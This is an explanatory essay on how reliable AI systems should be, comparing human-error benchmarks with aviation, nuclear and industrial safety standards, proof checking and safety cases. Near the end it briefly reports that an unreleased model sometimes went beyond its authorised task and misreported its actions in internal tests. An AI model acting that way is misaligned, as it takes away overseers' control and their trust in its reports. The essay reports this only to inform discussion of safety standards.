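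The test would be strict about the strange errors that uneven skill produces. If a driverless car mistook a shadow for a wall and stopped on a railway line, its supplier would have to pay, because no careful driver would make that mistake.

The drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that the victims of 40 crashes would go without compensation and the firm would have less reason to prevent those crashes. The table also overstates the problem Abbott wants to solve, because even under strict liability a victim has to show that the car was defective, and some of the 60 crashes may have had another cause.

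The law could also remove the bias against machines by making the firm pay for every crash, whoever was driving. Human drivers would then cost it £10 million and driverless cars £6 million, and every victim would receive compensation. Abbott's own proposal starts from the human standard but eventually leads close to this. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, he would have courts ask what a computer would have done in the defendant's place. Few people could meet that standard, so those who still chose to drive might be liable even if they had done their best. In time, courts would judge computers against other computers too.

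### Work with and without an exact specification

People can hold a machine to a specification only if it has one. The specification for sorting a list is short and complete. The output must contain the same items as the input, in the right order. Anyone can tell whether a program has met this specification, and a program that fails on one list in 100 is broken.

No machine could meet a specification that demanded the right diagnosis every time, because patients with different illnesses can have the same symptoms and test results. Suppose 100 patients have the same cough and the same results from every test their doctor can do in the surgery. Ninety-seven have a cold and three have pneumonia. A doctor who tells all of them that they have a cold will be wrong three times, and neither a person nor a machine could do better with the same information.

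Advice is even harder to judge, because good advisers can disagree even after the event. Someone who turns down a job abroad never finds out how taking it would have turned out. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthony Bucci as observing that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses, while a chatbot has an open-ended set that nobody has specified. For such uses, the only standard available may be a good human adviser.

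Most professional work combines judgment with rules that can be followed exactly. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a legal argument persuasive, but every case it cites has to exist, and lawyers have been fined for citing invented ones. A hospital could require its diagnostic program to recommend an X-ray whenever it estimates the risk of pneumonia at more than 2%. The program can follow this rule every time, even though some of its estimates will be wrong.

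It makes more sense to apply the machine standard to the parts of a task that have an exact specification than to accept or reject it for a whole system. Axbom's calculator comparison is fair when a chatbot adds up a bill, but much less fair when it suggests a name for a boat.

### How an unreliable model can give reliable results

A model that is often wrong can still deliver results as dependable as a calculator's if a reliable program checks them. This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 is right. The method has three steps:

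1. The model proposes an answer.
2. A separate program checks it against an exact specification.
3. If the answer fails, the model tries again, and the user sees only an answer that has passed.

The model's mistakes then waste time but do no other harm. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, the model will need 20 attempts on average.

The checker has to be much more reliable than the model. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one in every 1,000 wrong answers. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker accepts 5,000 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Nearly 2% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, about 19 times the checker's own rate of false acceptance, because the model produces many more wrong answers than right ones.

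Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives mathematicians an exceptionally good way to check them. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small core program tests each step against fixed rules of logic. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines receiving a purported proof in a letter from a stranger. She would have to spend hours studying every line, whereas a program like Lean could check the logic for her, and flattery would not affect the result.

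On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

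OpenAI had to withdraw three mathematics papers within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One proof had a wrong plus or minus sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that this error ruined the proof's central argument and a construction that the other two papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have released the Lean-checked results first.

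Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the AI-generated mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published to prove correct or repairable, but he worries about those without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures could help mathematicians judge how far to trust the unchecked proofs, though they don't affect whether a Lean-checked proof is valid.

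A proof that Lean accepts can still prove the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody typed "every positive even number less than 2" by mistake, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended.

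The written paper can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. Even so, anyone who relied on the paper because of the Lean proof was relying on an argument that Lean had not checked.

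The proof checker Lean doesn't test whether a result is new or credits the right people. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that the model later translated its arguments into formal proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

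Few other fields have a checker as good as Lean. Programmers run tests on AI-written code, but a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. A law firm can look up every citation in a database, which would catch an invented case but not a real one that the brief misdescribes. The company with the bill-paying AI could add a simple program that blocks any payment unless the amount matches an order and the supplier has used the bank account before. That would stop many forged invoices, including some the clerk would have paid, but it couldn't check whether the supplier had done the work properly.

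## The case for safety-critical engineering standards

The program that blocks suspicious payments is a simple safety system. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have spent decades building such systems around parts that sometimes fail. They don't decide how reliable a part must be by asking how often a person would err or what the seller promised. They start from the harm that a failure could do:

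1. They list everything that could fail and what would happen next.
2. They grade each failure by how bad its consequences could be.
3. They set a tolerable probability for each grade, lower for worse failures.
4. They show by design, analysis and testing that the system stays within those limits before anyone relies on it.

Supporters of the engineering standard want developers to treat AI in the same way. The human standard is hard to apply when a rare failure does more damage than all the common ones together, and the engineering method is designed for that case. A company that had listed "sends £1 million to a criminal" as a possible failure of its bill-paying AI would have had to deal with it before the first payment. The method also has a good record. Commercial flying became one of the safest ways to travel while regulators applied it, although pilot training, weather forecasting and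 accident investigation improved too.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, failures fall into five grades:

| Grade | Possible effect | Highest tolerable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
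| Minor | Some physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last figure comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each can account for a hundredth of that total, or one accident per billion hours.

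Suppose 5,000 airliners of the same model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 450 million hours in all. A type of failure exactly at the limit has about a 36% chance of happening at least once in that time. If all 100 types of failure were at the limit, the fleet would have about 45 accidents. So even an extremely strict limit on each type of failure doesn't guarantee a perfect aircraft.

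The FAA treats failure probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgement, and may reject a design that meets the numerical targets. Designers also have to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and make sure that its failure would not be catastrophic.

The method can still go wrong if a manufacturer misjudges the effects of a failure. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The company assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction and counter it. In 2018 and 2019, two crews failed to regain control after false readings, and 346 people died. Congress responded with a new law in 2020, and the FAA's current guidance implements part of it by asking manufacturers to document more clearly both failures and pilots' response times to them.

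### Nuclear plants and shared causes

Nuclear engineers also calculate the probability of chains of failures. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in ten years, its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and its batteries run down too soon one time in 100. If these events are independent, the plant loses all power about once in a million years (1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100). Rabanser and colleagues report that the American nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures. Such analyses also estimate radiation doses, health effects and economic losses.

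Multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts gives a very wrong answer if one event can cause several of the failures. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and caused a tsunami that flooded the backup generators and some of the batteries. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes as well as estimate how often each part fails by itself.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

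Factories and chemical plants use a general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a plant needs a higher level where a failure would do more harm. PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the permitted range for each:

| Level | Systems needed at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Systems needed more often or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
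|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

An emergency valve on a chemical tank may do nothing for years, so engineers measure how likely it is to stick when it has to close. A furnace controller runs continuously, so they measure its failures per hour. The two measures agree for a system needed about once a year. A valve that is needed once a year and sticks once in 10,000 demands fails about once in 88 million hours, close to the SIL 4 limit of once in 100 million hours.

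Anyone who applies these levels to AI has to use the column that matches how often the system is used. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 emergency calls a day and misses a heart attack in one call out of 10,000. It might seem to reach SIL 4, yet it would miss a heart attack every ten days. The hourly limit applies to a system this busy, and to meet it, the AI could miss no more than one in about 4 billion calls. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below one in 100,000, but that is the strict end of the range for rarely used systems, whose limit is one in 10,000.

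A plant can often reach a higher level by testing an ordinary part more often. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of *λ* (lambda) per hour and engineers test it every *T* hours, the chance that it is broken when someone needs it is about

*λT*/2

The formula divides by two because a fault goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between tests. With one hidden fault per million hours, a yearly test gives a probability of about 1 in 230, which is SIL 2. A monthly test gives about 1 in 2,700, which is SIL 3. The formula assumes that every test finds any fault present. The standard also sets requirements for backup parts and for how engineers develop the system, so a low failure rate isn't enough by itself.

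### Why regulators certify software by how people made it

Engineers know how often valves stick because thousands of similar valves have worn out. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when some combination of events triggers a mistake in its code. Every copy contains the same mistake, so three computers running the same program may all fail at the same moment, and adding copies gives little protection. Nobody can measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours in advance either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

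Regulators examine how a company developed its software, which the FAA calls development assurance. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, requires more work the more severe a possible failure would be. For the most critical programs, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, have someone other than the author check much of the work, and test every decision in the code.

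Suppose a program should reverse the engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough to show that both conditions matter. In the first, both conditions are met and the thrust should reverse. In each of the other two, a different condition is not met, and the thrust should not reverse.

Careful development is only indirect evidence of reliability, because it makes mistakes less likely but doesn't produce a failure rate. A program can also carry out a bad requirement perfectly, as Boeing's software did when it pushed a plane's nose down in response to a false sensor reading. Even so, certified aircraft software has seldom caused an accident, which suggests that the process removes most dangerous mistakes.

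### As low as reasonably practicable

English law requires companies to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that this means an employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Ladkin (2008) notes that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets this requirement.

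Suppose a factory press has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing someone, and the factory will use it for 20 years. A £5,000 guard would cut the annual risk to 1 in 10,000, preventing an average of 0.018 deaths over that time. If the factory values preventing a death at £2 million, this benefit is worth £36,000, so the factory has to fit the guard. Rebuilding the press for £3 million would cut the risk further, to 1 in 100,000, but the added benefit would be only £3,600, less than 1/800 of the cost, so the factory doesn't have to rebuild it.

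Under this principle, a developer whose AI already had a failure rate below its target would still have to take a cheap precaution that lowered the rate further, but wouldn't have to keep spending until the rate reached zero. How much to spend depends on how much harm a failure could do, which is one reason the standard can be very strict about medical doses and relaxed about film recommendations.

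### A test of AI agents based on engineering practice

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, looked for ideas about reliability that aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries share. They found four and designed twelve measurements for AI agents around them:

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Results, actions and costs over repeated runs |
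| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Its stated confidence compared with its results |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | How often it broke a rule, and how seriously |

The most informative measurement is outcome consistency, which depends on how often an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is

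(2*p* − 1)²

Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund, and an airline's agent approves it in three runs out of five. Then *p* is 0.6 and 2*p* − 1 is 0.2, so the score is 0.04.

| Successful runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The researchers average this score over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task has the same accuracy but scores only 0.04. An agent that always fails every task also scores 1, so a buyer needs to know the accuracy too. With only five runs, luck raises the scores of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2, although its true score is zero.

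The researchers measure predictability as one minus the Brier score, which is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Safety has a separate score:

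1 − *v* × *h*

*v* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule, and *h* is the average seriousness of those breaches. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe breach in 2% of tasks gets the same score, 0.98, as one that commits a minor breach in 8%. This scale puts much less distance between minor and severe breaches than aviation's does, where a catastrophic failure has to be about a million times rarer than a minor one. To apply the engineering standard, a developer would need to look at the severe breaches separately.

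The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of data and introduced faults with a probability of 20%.

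Over the 24 months that the models span, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The individual results were uneven:

- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. On GAIA, though, recent models were no better at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, and some were worse.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents often failed on a task that they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
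- Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely.
- Most models coped well with faulty tools and altered data formats. Many still did worse when the researchers only reworded the instruction.
- The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe breaches were rare. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

None of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested was close to always being right. Some people expect models to become reliable automatically as they become more capable, and the researchers agree that an agent that was always right would also be consistent.

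Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The researchers used one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. A language model judged which actions broke the rules, and it can make mistakes. The researchers also turned off randomness, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. There are other reasonable ways to combine the measurements into one score.

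The study supports the claim that accuracy is a poor substitute for reliability. It doesn't show how far agents are from an aviation target, because 825 runs per model on GAIA are too few to detect a failure that happens once in a million. The study presents its measurements as a first step towards a formal standard.

### Missing specifications and open-ended uses

Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. People may disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance when an agent gets the right result by breaking a rule. Nobody knows in advance what requests an agent will receive, and the websites and tools it uses keep changing.

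Systems that learn from examples have the further problem of lacking a full specification, because developers use examples when they can't write down a complete rule. For instance, nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian looks like. "An upright figure with two legs" leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child crouching to pick up a ball. Engineers therefore have no complete set of requirements to trace to the code. Testing every decision in the code doesn't help either, because a single photograph can pass through every calculation in a network without showing how the network will treat the next photograph.

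Even listing what could go wrong with a general-purpose model is difficult. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model designed to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access and added tests, training and monitoring before restoring limited use.

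These objections are strong against requiring developers to prove a failure rate for everything a chatbot might do, but weaker against the rest of the engineering method, which already has ways to handle failures whose probability nobody can calculate. For example, people evacuate aircraft in so many different circumstances that manufacturers can't calculate how likely escape slides and emergency lighting are to fail. The FAA therefore exempts this equipment from the probability limits and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

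A company can do the same with its bill-paying AI. The AI rarely makes its £1 million mistake, but the losses average £1,000 per 100 payments. Suppose the bank refuses any payment above £10,000 without a manager's signature. The average loss then falls to at most £10 per 100 payments, as long as the manager spots the fraud and the criminal can't submit many smaller invoices instead. The company has made the AI much safer without making it more accurate or knowing why it was fooled.

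Limiting what an AI may do also allows different requirements for different uses of the same model. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A lower requirement for a supervised agent makes sense only if the supervisor notices its mistakes. Requirements should also depend on how severe a failure would be. The FAA requires proof that an aircraft's entertainment system won't endanger the aircraft, but not that it will play films.

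### Could strict targets keep out safer machines?

Defenders of the human standard worry that applying aviation's targets would keep machines that are safer than people out of use. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one per 3.3 million hours, about 300 times aviation's limit of one per billion hours. A driverless car that was ten times as safe as a human driver would still have accidents at 30 times the limit, and RAND's calculations suggest that keeping such cars off the road could lead to many deaths.

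This comparison makes aviation's standard look stricter than it is. The limit of one per billion hours applies to each way an aircraft could fail, whereas the figure for drivers covers all fatal accidents. The combined limit for all of an aircraft's systems is one accident per 10 million hours, which is only about three times stricter than human driving, so a car ten times as safe as a human driver would meet it.

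The engineering standard also requires only that the tolerable failure rate reflect the harm, so a regulator could base the rate for cars on human drivers' current record instead of copying aviation's numbers. Proof is a more serious problem, because a car might be ten times as safe as human drivers while its maker has too little evidence to show it. A strict demand for evidence before use is therefore easiest to defend when waiting does little harm, or when a failure could be far worse than any a person would cause.

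### Standards for learned components

Regulators and standards bodies have begun to adapt the process-based approach to machine learning. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist or work with people. Developers have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that its training data represent those conditions, and test the trained system on separate data. EASA calls this learning assurance. The guidance covers systems that finish learning before they enter service, so the version in the aircraft is the one engineers tested.

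The International Organization for Standardization published a similar document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in the same year. It is a specification, a step short of a full international standard. Under it, carmakers derive the AI component's safety requirements from those of the whole car. They look for gaps in the training data, present evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the component after the car is sold.

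These documents partly replace the missing specification with a description of the operating conditions and the data. For example, a camera system might have to detect people of every height, between 5 and 80 metres away, in rain and at night. Engineers can check whether the data include enough short people on rainy nights, but they can't be sure the system has learned the right lesson from those examples. KataGo trained on many attacks on rings of stones and still lost to new variations. The approach is also much easier to apply to a camera system than to a chatbot with open-ended uses.

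### Safety cases

When no single test can show whether a system is safe enough, engineers often write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the bill-paying AI might start with the claim that fraud will cost the company less than £20,000 a year. Engineers would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the AI can't get round the £10,000 limit and that managers reject most forged invoices, and each claim would need its own evidence. If a test showed that managers approved half of the forgeries, a reader could see which part of the argument had failed.

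A safety case is useful only if somebody independent tries to find what is wrong with it, because a company that wants to release a product has a motive to write a favourable argument. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared and checked it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades.

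AI companies have recently started to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a score rewards success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines include secure records of what agents do and monitoring that can automatically pause a training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they don't cover how companies use or release a model after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review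 before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised task or failed to report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation. This resembles the engineering standard, because the developer had to be satisfied before the public could use the model, however capable it was.

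OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An aircraft manufacturer can compare a calculated probability with a limit of one in a billion, but OpenAI's requirement has no number for an outsider to check. Whether a model passes therefore depends largely on the judgement of the company that built it.

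## How often human experts make mistakes

A company needs to know how much harm a person does to tell whether an AI would do less. A regulator needs the same information to base a tolerable failure rate on the current human record. Researchers have measured or estimated human error in many kinds of work, and their figures range from more than half of cases to one in 10 billion decisions. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and how hard the cases were.

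### Missed diagnoses

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often doctors miss dangerous diseases. It multiplies error rates for 15 diseases, taken from earlier clinical studies, by the number of Americans who get each disease in a year. For example, about 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, and doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in about 17.5% of cases, or about 166,000 strokes.

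| Disease | Share of cases missed or diagnosed late |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% |
| Sepsis | 9.9% |
| Stroke | 17.5% |
| Lung cancer | 22.5% |
| Spinal abscess | 62.1% |

Hospitals have quick, standard tests for a heart attack. A spinal abscess is rare and may begin with nothing more than back pain.

Averaged over the vascular diseases, infections and cancers in the study, doctors missed 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% of patients died or were permanently disabled after a missed diagnosis. But Americans make more than a billion medical visits a year, mostly for less dangerous problems, so the chance of such harm on any one visit is below 0.1%. An AI that missed 5% of dangerous diseases would miss fewer than half as many cases as doctors do, but its error rate would look very high if it were compared with the rate of harm per visit.

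The total of 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year is much less certain than the rates for single diseases. Newman-Toker and colleagues give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting cases lowered the estimate to 549,000. They don't know how many of those deaths and disabilities a prompt diagnosis would have prevented. They also didn't count healthy people who were told they were ill.

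Studies of particular settings use other denominators. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed the records of 347 hospital patients and found a diagnostic error in 52 (15%), of whom 43 came to some harm. *Factors and impact of physicians’ diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* cites an estimate of about 5% for American outpatients, and *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate of 5.7% for visits to emergency departments, with serious harm in 0.3%. According to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*, ten organisations of emergency doctors objected to the evidence and reasoning in a government-commissioned report on emergency departments by Newman-Toker's team. Part of the difficulty is that emergency doctors first try to find and treat whatever might kill the patient, and a final diagnosis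 can come later.

Radiologists' measured error rate depends on which images are counted. In 1949 the American radiologist Leo Henry Garland reported that experienced colleagues missed about 30% of chest X-rays that showed disease. Later reviews put the everyday error rate at 3% to 5% of all images, most of which are normal. These figures can both be correct. If 120 of every 1,000 images show disease and radiologists miss 30% of those, they miss 36, or 3.6% of the total.

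### Fingerprints, bullets and handwriting

Doctors often can't be sure what the right diagnosis was, but forensic researchers can test examiners on fingerprints collected from known people, so the researchers know which ones match. Such tests were rare until recently. Some experts had claimed that fingerprint identification was "infallible" when experienced examiners did it, according to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*.

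The first large test was *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by Bradford Ulery and colleagues. They gave 169 American examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. One print in each pair was a smudged or partial mark like those people leave at crime scenes, and the other was a clearer print from a known person.

An examiner who declares a match between prints from different people makes a false positive error, which could send an innocent person to prison. The examiners made six of these errors in 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1%. The opposite error, a false negative, is ruling out the person who left the print. The examiners did this in 7.5% of comparisons where the prints did match, and 85% of them did it at least once. Yet 65% had said they were unaware of having made such a mistake since their training.

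A second examiner would have caught every false positive, since no two examiners made the same one. False negatives were harder to catch. If examiners erred independently, two of them would both rule out the right person in 0.56% of cases (7.5% of 7.5%). Ulery's team estimated 0.85%, because the errors were correlated. Some pairs of prints were more misleading than others, so examiners tended to make mistakes on the same ones.

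Fingerprint examiners don't always agree with themselves either. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive".

Later studies of related tasks also found that examiners were cautious about false positives. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 examiners on prints that a computer had picked from the FBI's database because they looked alike. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports a test of 226 examiners on palm prints. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, had 173 volunteers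 decide whether the same gun had fired two bullets or cartridge cases.

| Evidence | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Palm prints | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets | 0.66% | 2.87% |
| Cartridge cases | 0.93% | 1.87% |

When the overall error rate is low, a few people can make many of the errors. One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2025 fingerprint study, and a small number of examiners made most of the firearms errors.

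Error rates also depend on how researchers count cases where examiners decline to decide. The 4.2% in the table is a share of all responses to matching prints, including "inconclusive" and "no value". As a share of definite answers, it would be 6.3%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected to a handwriting study that included inconclusive answers in its total. Examiners in that study wrongly attributed two samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Excluding the inconclusive decisions raises the rate to 3.6%. Comparisons between an AI and human examiners should count abstentions the same way for both.

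All these examiners knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the 2011 study used deliberately difficult pairs and left out the second check that laboratories require before reporting a match.

### Experts who disagree about the same case

Prison sentences and insurance premiums can't be checked against a known correct answer, but researchers can give several professionals the same case and measure how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" and collected many examples in their book *Noise* (2021).

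At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10% of their average price. The typical difference was 55%, which is the gap between quotes of £7,250 and £12,750. In an older study, 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

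Noise is different from bias, a tendency to err in the same direction. For numerical estimates, the two combine as follows:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose insurance adjusters put repair costs £300 too high on average, and their estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of £400. Their typical error, the square root of the sum of the squares of these two figures, is £500. Averaging four adjusters' independent estimates would halve the scatter and reduce the typical error to about £360. A program that always overestimated by £300 would have a typical error of £300, even though it was wrong every time. This consistency is one reason the simple rules that Meehl studied could match experts.

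Disagreement between experts also sets a minimum error rate when a question has a right answer. If two doctors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question in 20% of cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 10%. The true average could be much higher, since they can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Blunders in solved chess positions

Chess endgames allow human decisions to be checked against perfect play, because programs have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with six or fewer pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared those solutions with 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments. It counted a move as a blunder if it gave up a guaranteed win or draw.

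They measured the difficulty of a position by the share of legal moves that were blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 of them would throw away the win, that share, *β* (beta), is 0.9. A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

blunder rate = *β*/(*c* − (*c* − 1)*β*)

Here *c* is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It was about 15 for the internet players and about 100 for the tournament players. The formula then gives these blunder rates:

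| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Internet players | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The tournament players were much better at every level of difficulty, but they did worse on the hardest positions than the internet players did on the easiest. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than weak amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. Among the internet players, an extra 600 rating points did not make up for a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of available moves that were blunders. A player with that rating advantage would expect to take about 97% of the points in a match.

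In games where each side had three minutes in total, the blunder rate stayed nearly constant until a player had about ten seconds left, then rose sharply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, probably because people stop to think when they don't know what to do.

Anderson and colleagues compared the three influences by training a program to predict blunders. Half the moves in the sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left.

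So you can tell little about a player from a single move, but small differences per move add up over a game, which is why the stronger player usually wins. Skill also mattered more among players facing exactly the same position, where ratings alone predicted blunders 62% of the time. In a few common positions, though, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

Fast endgames are very different from medicine, and the study doesn't show whether difficulty matters as much there. If it does, a hospital that sends its hardest cases to its best specialists may find that they have the highest error rate. An AI tested on routine cases could then have a lower error rate than those specialists without being any better.

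### Error probabilities for industrial tasks

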